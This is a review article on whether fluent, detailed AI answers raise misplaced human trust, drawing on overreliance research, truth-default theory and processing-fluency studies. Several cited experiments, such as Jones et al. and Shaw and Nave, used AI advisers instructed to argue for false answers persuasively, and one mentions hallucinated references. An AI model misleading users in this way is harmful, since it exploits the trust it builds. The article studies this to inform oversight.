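# Why richer and more fluent AI outputs may increase misplaced human trust

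## What it means for trust in an AI output to be misplaced

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) output is misplaced when it is higher than the output's reliability supports. Users often cannot directly tell whether an answer is correct, so they judge it partly by how easily it reads, how much explanation comes with it, whether it looks finished, and sometimes whether a voice or a face delivers it. Researchers study whether fluent and richly presented output makes misplaced trust more common, both among ordinary users and among people whose job is to oversee AI. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on the overseer noticing errors.

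Suppose someone asks an AI system which planet has the shortest day, and it answers "Saturn". Someone else asks the same question and is told that it is Saturn, which turns once in about ten and a half hours, so fast that its equator bulges. Both answers are equally wrong, because Jupiter turns in just under ten hours, but the details about Saturn in the longer answer are true. Those details don't help a reader who knows no astronomy and cannot look anything up, because an equally good sentence could accompany the right answer or an even worse one. A reader with an encyclopaedia can compare the longer answer's figure for Saturn with Jupiter's.

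*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it got these details wrong almost every time. GPT-5.5 and two other newer models often got them right, so the experiments measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often current AI gives them. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with access to it declined 6% of the time. A later experiment also measured confidence. With AI available, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

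Those participants ended up more confident and less often correct. However, the experiments do not isolate the effect of polish, because they compared having an answer with having none. A one-word wrong answer might have misled participants just as much.

### Fluency, richness, trust and reliance

Fluency is how easily a person reads, hears or takes in a message. Richness is how much a message includes beyond the bare answer, such as an explanation, a voice, images or a face. AI output often has plenty of both, but one can increase without the other. Simplifying a sentence's grammar makes it more fluent without making it richer. Adding a dense table of rotation periods to the answer about Saturn would make it richer but harder for most people to read.

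Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on an output or a system. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, separate the trust users feel from the trustworthiness a system has, and complain that one word covers both. Reliance is acting on an output, which researchers measure by how often people adopt the AI's answer. A traveller may doubt a translation app but use it because there is nobody to ask, and a bookkeeper may trust a program completely but redo the sums because the firm requires it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions people make with AI advice, and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should.

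Overreliance means adopting an AI answer that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, usually unintended, and notes that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Overreliance can therefore rise even when nobody's trust changes. For example, if a system gets worse without its users noticing and they keep adopting its answers at the same rate, they will adopt more wrong ones.

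A single accepted error does not prove that trust was misplaced. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and a user with no better source accepts every output. The usual definition counts the five accepted errors as overreliance, yet the user's trust may be exactly as high as it should be. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise this definition for a related reason in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. If researchers judge each acceptance by its outcome, they cannot distinguish a mistaken belief about how often the AI is right from a poor choice in the particular case. Guo and colleagues prefer to look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and to define overreliance as siding with the AI more often than an ideally rational decision-maker would. Their objection seems sound. The usual definition survives mostly because it is easy to measure, and it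 does no harm as long as nobody uses it to judge the user.

Even counting adoptions is not straightforward, because a person whose wrong answer matches the AI's might have made the same mistake alone. For this reason, in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, researchers asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, so that they could count changes of mind. This procedure suits systems that give a single recommendation, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it suits chatbots less well, because people refine their requests over many turns and may keep one part of a reply while rejecting another.

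Scrutiny is observable checking, such as opening sources, asking follow-up questions, testing code, or recomputing a total. It can change without reliance changing. A careful reader may open three sources that all contain the same mistake and still adopt the wrong answer. Another reader may reject a correct answer without checking anything. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording clicks on sources and follow-up questions alongside people's answers, because heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look fine.

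### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A person deciding whether to accept an AI output can mistakenly accept an error or reject a correct answer. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying how people distinguish signals from noise, separates two factors behind these mistakes. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The acceptance threshold is how convincing an output must be before the person accepts it, whether or not it is correct. Langer and colleagues apply the same two concepts, which they call sensitivity and response bias, to people who check AI outputs for errors.

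The invented figures below are for readers who see 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in three versions.

| Version of the answers | Correct: accepted | Correct: rejected | Wrong: accepted | Wrong: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 45 | 30 | 70 |
| With feature A | 70 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| With feature B | 70 | 30 | 15 | 85 |

Suppose feature A is a more confident tone, and with it readers accept 15 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones. They have become more willing to accept answers, but no better at telling which are right. Now suppose feature B marks the exact step where a calculation fails, and with it readers accept 15 more correct answers and 15 fewer wrong ones. A study that tested only correct answers would find the same effect for both features.

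Psychologists usually put numbers on this with two formulas. If H is the share of correct outputs that people accept and F the share of wrong outputs that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means a low threshold, and a positive c a high one. For the plain answers and for feature A, d′ is the same, about 0.65, while c drops from 0.2 to −0.2. Feature B raises d′ to about 1.56.

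How often people follow AI advice varies widely between studies, mostly because their threshold for accepting it varies, and less because of differences in how well they tell right advice from wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a brief rationale either way. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to deepfake videos, in which the AI offered only a choice or a probability. When the advice contradicted their own answer,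 people adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

The formulas give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of −1.1 for the first pair of rates, and a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of 0.6 for the second. Both groups were poor at telling good advice from bad, and their thresholds differed widely. The comparison is too rough to attribute that difference to the chatbot's prose, because Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas some of Shaw and Nave's participants would have chosen the tempting answer without the assistant and so only appeared to follow it.

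Failing to tell good AI advice from bad can hurt performance more than following AI advice too often or too rarely overall. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall from ideal performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

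### When extra acceptance helps

A lower threshold can sometimes help, and simple algebra shows when. Let p be the share of questions the AI gets right. Let hc be how often the person, working alone, would be right on those questions, and hw how often the person would be right on the questions the AI gets wrong. Suppose some feature of the output raises acceptance by Dc where the AI is right and by Dw where it is wrong.

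Accepting a correct output makes the final answer correct, but the person would have been right anyway with probability hc, so each extra acceptance gains only 1 − hc. Accepting a wrong output loses whatever the person would have got right alone, which is hw. Weighting the two by how often each situation arises gives

change in accuracy = p·Dc·(1 − hc) − (1 − p)·Dw·hw.

The accuracy equation that Berger and colleagues use leads to the same result, but they assume that people's accuracy is the same for all questions and count acceptance only when the person and the AI disagree.

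Suppose people become 15 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. On their own, they would correctly answer 70% of the questions the AI gets right (hc = 0.7) and 50% of those it gets wrong (hw = 0.5). If the AI is right 80% of the time, the extra acceptance adds 3.6 points to their overall accuracy on questions the AI gets right and subtracts 1.5 on the others, for a net gain of 2.1 points. If the AI is right 60% of the time, they gain 2.7 points and lose 3.0, so their accuracy falls by 0.3 points. The gains and losses are equal when the AI is right 62.5% of the time.

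When acceptance of good and bad advice rises equally, as here, the formula reduces to the rise in acceptance multiplied by the AI's accuracy minus the person's own. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, while a simple text classifier was right 87% of the time. Accepting 15 percentage points more of its advice, good and bad alike, would have raised their accuracy by 5.4 points. In another, people judging the sentiment of book reviews were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so the same change would have lowered their accuracy by 0.6 points.

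In Shaw and Nave's study, people's accuracy was 45.8% without the assistant, 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong. With half the answers wrong, accuracy with the assistant averaged about 51%, so people did slightly better with it overall even though they followed four in five of its wrong answers. They were bad at these problems without help, so following wrong answers could not lower their accuracy much.

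This analysis assumes that people who do not accept the AI's answer use their own. They may instead search further, ask a colleague, or leave the question open, as happened with more than a third of the film answers when no AI was available. If rejecting an answer usually leads to a proper check, accepting a wrong one does more harm than the formula implies. The formula also gives every error the same weight, which is hard to defend when errors range from a wrong film detail to a wrong drug dose.

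### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that richer and more fluent output increases misplaced trust has four parts, the last of which is partly an inference from the others:

1. People accept messages unless something prompts them to doubt.
2. Ease and richness make doubt less likely.
3. In AI output, ease and richness track correctness only weakly.
4. So people check less and accept more errors.

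The first premise, which some researchers call the truth default, is a claim about communication in general. It must allow for people rejecting some of what they are told, because participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets rejected about two thirds of the correct advice that contradicted their own answers. This suggests that people are fairly strongly inclined to doubt advice when they already have an answer, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't have one.

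For the second premise, Gulati and Oliver list fluent, coherent language among the main things that make people trust chatbots, along with human-like manners, quick replies and ease of use. Their position paper contains no experiment of its own. Shaw and Nave likewise expect people to think less when an answer comes quickly and smoothly, but they allow that a surprising or hard-to-read AI answer can make people think more.

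The third premise is that language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe. If well-written answers really were right more often than clumsy ones, trusting them more would be reasonable and much of the argument would no longer hold. Better models alone do not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that as systems improve, the remaining errors will look more convincing and be harder to catch.

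The fourth step also assumes that doubt prompts people to check, but other things do too. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, participants consulted the AI less and got more answers right, though they still did far worse than people without it. Making checking easier also helps. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes maze experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance when following them took less effort than solving the maze. And if people accept more errors, they may also accept more correct answers. A fair test of the argument therefore has to keep the answers fixed, vary only how they read or look, include both right and wrong ones, and record whether anybody checked.

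## Truth-default theory and belief in what an AI says

The first premise, that people accept messages unless something prompts them to doubt, comes from research on lying. In hundreds of experiments, psychologists asked people to sort honest messages from deceptive ones. People got 54% right on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and they believed messages more often than they doubted them. Communication researcher Timothy Levine points out in *When to believe lies* that they did this even after being warned that some of the messages might be lies. He developed truth-default theory to explain these results.

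### The truth default and its triggers

*Truth-Default Theory* (Levine, 2014) distinguishes the truth default from truth bias. Truth bias is the tendency to believe other people's messages whether or not they are honest, and researchers measure it as the share of messages that people judge honest. The truth default, which helps produce this bias, is a state of mind in which people presume honesty, either because they never considered the possibility of deceit or because they looked for evidence of it and did not find enough. A juror who weighs a witness's story and then believes it may be truth-biased, but has considered that the story might be false, unlike a tourist who asks a stranger for directions and sets off.

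Experiments on lie detection can measure truth bias, but they disturb the default, because anyone who has to answer "Is this person lying?" is already thinking about lies. Levine cites experiments by David Clare, unpublished at the time, in which people took part in interviews or watched them on video. Among those who listed their thoughts before anyone had raised honesty, fewer than 5% mentioned it. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of research assistants in psychology laboratories, who often pose as fellow participants. The real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is near zero.

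To leave the default, a person needs a trigger. Levine's 2014 paper lists five kinds and leaves room for others:

- the speaker has an apparent motive to lie;
- the speaker's manner seems dishonest;
- the message contradicts itself;
- the message conflicts with something the listener knows;
- a third party warns the listener.

A strong enough trigger makes a person suspicious of a message, and they start to look for evidence. They need stronger grounds to conclude that the message is a lie than to become suspicious. If they don't find enough evidence, they may stay suspicious for a while but eventually go back to believing.

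In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, on his website, Levine recalls that he at first attributed truth bias to flawed or lazy thinking. He now considers it adaptive, because people could hardly cooperate if they had to verify everything they heard, and because most of what they hear is honest. In a national survey of 1,000 people that the 2014 paper cites, the most common number of lies told in the past day was zero, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies. Someone who believes what they hear will therefore usually be right, but will occasionally be deceived.

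### How accuracy depends on the share of true messages

Because truth-biased people believe most messages, they judge honest ones correctly more often than lies. Levine calls this the veracity effect. A model that he and Hee Sun Park published in 2001 follows from it. If p is the share of messages that are true, T the share of true messages that a person accepts, and R the share of false messages that the person rejects, then

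accuracy = p·T + (1 − p)·R.

A reader who accepts 80% of true statements and rejects 35% of false ones would be right 57.5% of the time when half the statements are true, and about 78% of the time when 95% are true. The reader is no better at detecting false statements in the second case and still accepts 65% of them, but encounters fewer.

Suspicion alone does little to help such a reader. According to Levine's 2021 paper, suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and the gains and losses cancel out. In signal detection theory, the reader above has a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.46. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, the reader would accept 59% of true statements and reject 59% of false ones, and so would be right 59% of the time regardless of how many statements are true. That accuracy is slightly higher than before if half the statements are true, but much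 lower if 95% are. Someone who starts doubting a highly accurate AI system's answers without any way to check them will do worse than someone who believes them all.

### From human lies to AI errors

Levine counts a message as honest if it has no deceptive purpose, even if it is inaccurate. By this definition, a chatbot that invents a reference without intent to mislead has sent an honest message, and a user who believes it has not missed a lie. Lie-detection experiments therefore do not directly show that people miss AI errors.

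*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies truth-default theory to AI. The essay opens with students who used references hallucinated by an AI, and it extends the theory's argument from honesty to accuracy. Levine holds that most information is accurate enough, that fact-checking is the best way to detect information that is not, and that people do not consider whether information is true unless a trigger prompts them to.

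Truth-default theory plausibly describes how people respond to AI, since a person who never considers that a message might be false will miss a mistake as easily as a lie. It gives weaker support for the claim that people are wise to believe an AI by default. Levine expects people to be honest because they seldom have a reason to lie and every society discourages lying, but neither fact affects how often a language model gets a tax rule right. Whether it is wise to believe an AI by default depends on how accurately it answers the user's questions, and the user often does not know how accurate it is.

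Fluent output removes the triggers for suspicion that come from a speaker's manner, such as hesitation and clumsy wording, but leaves others in place. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, collected 918 ratings of news fragments written by people or by older models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2. On average, the human and AI fragments did not differ significantly in how legitimate or how machine-like they seemed. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the wording of AI text makes readers suspicious.

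By Levine's account, people should lose little accuracy when these signs disappear, because manner is a poor guide to honesty, since some honest people are awkward and some liars are smooth. But an awkward manner can still prompt people to check what they are told. If a stumbling answer about a drug dose leads a nurse to look it up in a reference book, the nurse will find the correct dose even if the stumbling was weak evidence of a mistake.

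A well-written answer can still contradict itself, but someone reading quickly may miss the contradiction. Fluency doesn't hide a conflict with what the user already knows, but people often ask AI about things they don't know. An AI also rarely has an obvious motive to deceive, however its answers read. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, an experiment with 291 US adults, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trust in a fact-checker depended partly on how far it made people think of algorithms as more objective and precise than humans. Someone who believes this is unlikely to look for a motive. Third parties can still warn users, however fluent the output is.

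### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether people learn how far to rely on an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an AI adviser instructed to defend a particular answer. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always defended the correct answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant changed their mind. In some conditions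 participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and in others they got no feedback.

The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the final conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
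| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants received no feedback, an unhelpful assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them about as often as one that had been right four times in a row. In the second experiment, which had 128 participants, the rates were 89% and 90%. In the third, which had 420 participants and assigned feedback at random, the unhelpful assistant was slightly more persuasive, though the difference could be due to chance. Persuading people on the final question was also much harder in the third experiment, because they had already answered it correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Even so, nearly half of those who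 had talked to the unhelpful assistant without feedback gave up their correct answer.

With feedback, people became more careful, but not always careful enough. In the first experiment, 61% of those with the unhelpful assistant adopted its answer to the final question, although the group rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7 in a survey afterwards. They were unsure about that question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Reliance generally started high and fell when people saw errors, rather than building up as the assistant gave correct answers. The instructions had warned participants that the assistant might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically, so a general warning was clearly a weak trigger for suspicion, weaker than seeing the right answer.

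Participants could partly tell the assistant's true claims from its false ones. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, participants who were confident of their own answer and disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted its false claims relied on it just as much in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

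Static hints gave the assistant's answer in a single line, with no reasons. In the final round of the third experiment, where every answer was wrong, 17% of people followed a hint and 42% followed an assistant they had talked to. This suggests that richer output leads people to accept more errors, but it also led them to accept more correct answers. In the early rounds without feedback, people followed 25% of correct hints and 32% of wrong ones, compared with 81% and 48% in conversation. Conversation therefore raised acceptance of correct answers by 56 percentage points and of wrong ones by 16, so it made people better at telling the two apart as well as more willing to accept answers overall. The comparison is slightly imperfect because each participant in those rounds had an assistant that was always right or always wrong.

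The improvement also depended on how confident people already were. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a language model arguing for the truth had an advantage over one arguing for a falsehood of about 17 points when the listener was 90% confident, and about one point at 50%. Since people tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, the advantage in ordinary use is probably closer to one point.

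In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from another participant, who had the same instructions as GPT-5. GPT-5 was more persuasive than these human advisers and gained much more from a good record. However, its messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers often knew too little to explain even a correct answer well, so the result does not isolate the effect of fluency. Participants were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the unhelpful assistant thought it almost equally likely that the assistant had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

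Participants in these experiments could not consult outside sources, earned nothing extra for correct answers, and faced a model instructed to argue for falsehoods, whereas a model that makes an ordinary error does not argue for it as persistently. They also had to reconsider their answer after every conversation, so the results concern truth bias when people are prompted to reconsider more than the truth default itself. Users who are not asked to reconsider might doubt the AI even less.

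### Belief as a first step or as an informed guess

Levine took part of his theory from the psychologist Dan Gilbert, who argued in 1991 that understanding begins as belief. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, explain the old dispute behind this idea. In the view associated with Descartes, the mind first takes in a statement and then decides whether to accept it. In the view Gilbert drew from Spinoza, people accept a statement as they understand it and can only reject it afterwards, which takes time and attention, so a tired or hurried reader may never do so.

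Gilbert's account covers statements of any kind, so it applies to AI errors more easily than a theory of honesty does. It also suggests why fluency could matter. Readers may see less reason to go back and question a statement that is easy to take in, perhaps only because they have seen it before.

In *ALIED* (short for "adaptive lie detector"), Street (2015) denies that there is any default. On this account, people look for information about the particular statement, such as a confession or a revealing detail, and when they find little, they rely on what they know about the setting. Most people tell the truth in everyday life, so believing them is a sensible guess. In a setting where lies are common, the same reasoning leads to disbelief, and Street cites evidence that police officers, who expect suspects to lie, are biased towards seeing lies. Street adds that people can disbelieve as quickly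 and easily as they believe, which should not happen if disbelief always required an extra step. Levine, however, reports that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data.

Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that leads to a judgement of lying can count as a trigger. The objection is reasonable, because whenever a user doubts an AI's answer, a researcher can afterwards pick out something in the answer and call it the trigger. The theory makes a testable prediction only when the researcher names the trigger in advance, as Jones and colleagues in effect did with feedback.

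Their results fit Street's account at least as well as Levine's. When participants disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of them, while human advisers persuaded 50%. A default of believing everybody would not by itself produce this gap. Nobody had told participants whether their adviser was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 worked it out, and they may have expected an AI to know the answers. GPT-5 may also have argued better. Without feedback, people had no good way to learn that their assistant was bad, so they had little reason to revise their first guess.

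The two accounts suggest different remedies. Users need something that interrupts them and prompts doubt if Levine is right, but if Street is right, they need to know how often the AI is wrong on the kind of question they are asking.

### Why people doubt the news

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero describe a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants that seems to contradict the truth default. People judging news were fairly good at telling true items from false ones. When they were wrong, they more often rejected a true item than accepted a false one, but the truth default would lead us to expect the opposite pattern of errors.

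The request to judge might explain part of this. Researchers in such studies ask people whether items are true, and Levine regards that question as a trigger in itself. But researchers who study lie detection also ask people to judge, and they find truth bias. People's expectations of the setting are a more likely explanation. Someone who thinks online news is full of falsehoods has a reason to lean towards disbelief, just as Street's police officers do.

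A general disposition to trust other people seems to matter less. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) found in three studies with 679 people that more trusting people were no more likely to judge statements true. Participants in the first study called just over half of 37 statements true, but a roughly even split was to be expected because the researchers had picked statements on which an earlier group was divided. The result therefore doesn't show that asking people to judge statements removes truth bias.

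Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's own experiment is more useful here because everyone in it had to judge the texts and only the format varied. They gave 405 people four short health texts, two true and two false, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. People generally rated the true texts as more credible. But they found the false ones, such as a text promoting urine therapy, more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as an article. Being asked to judge cannot explain that difference, and neither can a special trust in AI, since the forum format had a similar effect. Two false texts are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result suggests that people do not automatically apply their wariness of news articles to conversations. Chatbot users also normally have nobody asking them to judge whether each reply is true.

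A second AI system could ask that question, but language models may be more likely than people to judge a message honest. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and language models on whether messages were honest. People judged between 59% and 64% of the messages honest, depending on how the researchers phrased the question, and were right 50% to 53% of the time. The models judged between 67% and 99% of them honest. GPT-4, now an old model, did not flag possible deception unless the researchers asked about it. If half the messages in a set are lies, a judge that calls 99% of the messages honest can catch at most one lie in fifty.

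## Processing fluency and why easy statements seem true

The second premise is that ease and richness make doubt less likely. The evidence about ease comes mostly from experiments on what psychologists usually call processing fluency. In a typical experiment, researchers make some trivia sentences easier to process without changing what they claim, and people judge the truth of each sentence on its own. People often judge the easier sentences to be truer, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what makes them easier.

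### Where ease comes from

A statement can be easy to process for several reasons:

- the print is clear, or the voice is easy to hear;
- the words are common and the grammar is simple;
- the parts of the message fit together and fit what the reader already knows;
- the subject or the phrasing is familiar, even though the claim is new;
- the reader has met the same claim before.

Perceptual fluency is the ease of seeing or hearing something, such as clearly printed text. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping its meaning. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) adds the ease of retrieving a statement from memory.

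Wording can affect how true a statement seems, even when the meaning stays the same. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe an experiment in which people thought aphorisms more likely to be true when they rhymed. Participants judged "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", although both make the same claim.

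### How ease becomes a judgement of truth

Suppose someone has to say whether the city of Osorno is in Chile, and has no idea. According to fluency theories, their judgement develops roughly like this:

1. They read the sentence, either smoothly or with some effort.
2. Smooth reading produces a slight feeling of ease.
3. Lacking better evidence, they treat this feeling as a clue to whether the sentence is true.
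4. They interpret the clue with a rule of thumb, usually without noticing it: things that come easily are things they have heard before or that fit what they know.
5. They conclude that Osorno probably is in Chile.

People notice their feelings more readily than they notice what caused them, as Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. A coherent argument is easier to follow, and may deserve more belief. Clear print also makes an argument easier to follow, but has no bearing on whether it is right. If the two kinds of ease feel alike, a reader may take the ease that comes from clear print as a sign that the argument is coherent.

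People make a similar mistake with memory. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which people read a list of real words, pronounceable non-words such as "HENSION" and awkward ones such as "STOFWUS", and later had to say which items they had seen before. They falsely recognised the pronounceable non-words most often, even though real words were easier to read. People expect real words to be easy to read, but the ease of reading "HENSION" was unexpected, and they mistook it for familiarity.

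Someone who has heard a claim before may believe it because it feels easy to process, but they may also believe it because they remember hearing it, without relying on any feeling.

### Statements in easy and hard colours

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested the effect of reading ease by changing only the colour of the print. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements like "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen in either easy-to-read colours (blue and red) or harder ones (green, yellow and light blue). The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true significantly more often. The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, but Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that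 makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

Later experiments give less support to such a general rule. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments modelled on a 2008 study in which a sudden switch from faint to clear print had made statements seem truer. Participants read the clear statements faster, so the print did affect processing, but they did not judge those statements truer, even when the switch was unexpected. After combining their data with the published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

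The kind of ease also seems to matter. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) varied two kinds at once. In the first experiment, 264 people saw trivia statements in clear or faint print, having read some of the same claims earlier in different words. Some judged whether the statements were true, and others judged how attractive they looked. Earlier exposure influenced judgements of truth more than clear print did, while clear print had the stronger influence on judgements of appearance. Since print had that influence on appearance, its smaller effect on truth is hard to explain by saying the contrast was too weak. People can apparently distinguish kinds of ease to some extent and give more weight to the kind that seems relevant.

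### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

Most of the evidence linking ease to belief comes from studies of repetition. In the classic experiment, published in 1977, people rated the truth of forty statements, such as the true claim that lithium is the lightest metal and the false claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. In a later session they rated a set of forty that included twenty repeats, and they gave the repeats higher ratings. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

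Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies had reported suspiciously large effects, a pattern expected if journals seldom publish small studies that find no effect. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g is the difference between averages in standard deviations. Roughly, if people would call half of a set of new statements true, an effect of this size would lead them to call about 64% of them true when they saw them again.

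Repeating a statement makes it seem only modestly more true. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found that 567 people rated the truth of new statements at 4.14 on average on a seven-point scale, and repeated ones at 4.52. Both averages are close to the midpoint, so people were typically still unsure about the repeated statements, only a little less so. Further repetition adds less and less. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose most at the second encounter.

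The effect is modest but hard to avoid. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, people who accepted climate science rated claims typical of climate sceptics as less true than claims typical of climate scientists, but a single earlier exposure raised their ratings of the sceptical claims by about half a point on a six-point scale. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts. In signal detection terms, repetition lowers the threshold for accepting a statement as true without improving people's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

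Fluency is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In three experiments with 1,020 people, Mikell and Powell tested whether reading one statement changes belief in another that follows from it or conflicts with it. For example, one statement was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, and another was that the space shuttle Columbia had disintegrated over Texas in 2003. A reader has to reason through several steps to see the conflict. Reading a statement changed belief in such distant implications, and could make people less inclined to believe a claim that contradicted it. Fluency cannot readily explain a fall in belief, because reading the first statement should not make the second harder to process. People may partly just believe what they read, as Gilbert's account would predict.

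The meta-analysis covers claims that people see more than once. It does not measure how good prose affects belief in a new claim from an AI system, so the figure of 0.37 does not estimate how much fluent AI writing increases belief.

### Ease as a learned and often valid cue

Psychologists have often treated the influence of ease as a bias, but Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on it can be reasonable. People learn from experience that easy statements are usually true. The argument uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a statement is true once a person has found it easy:

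P(true | easy) = P(easy | true)·P(true) / [P(easy | true)·P(true) + P(easy | false)·P(false)].

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and first assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy to process. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) are then equal and cancel out, so P(true | easy) equals P(true). If most of the statements people encounter are true, most of the easy ones are true too.

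In one worked example, a person sees 100 easy statements, 90 of them true, and calls 60% of them true regardless of content. The person judges 54 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones correctly, 58 in total, while someone tossing a coin would get about 50 right. The 60% figure comes from an experiment in which students called about 59% of repeated statements true.

It is reasonable to believe easy statements when most statements are true, but that doesn't mean ease helps people tell true statements from false ones. If 90 out of 100 statements are true, a person who believes all of them will be right 90 times without considering how easy any of them feel. For ease to be informative, true statements must feel easy more often than false ones do. Suppose 70% of statements are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones feel easy. An easy statement is then true 78% of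 the time, and a hard one 61% of the time.

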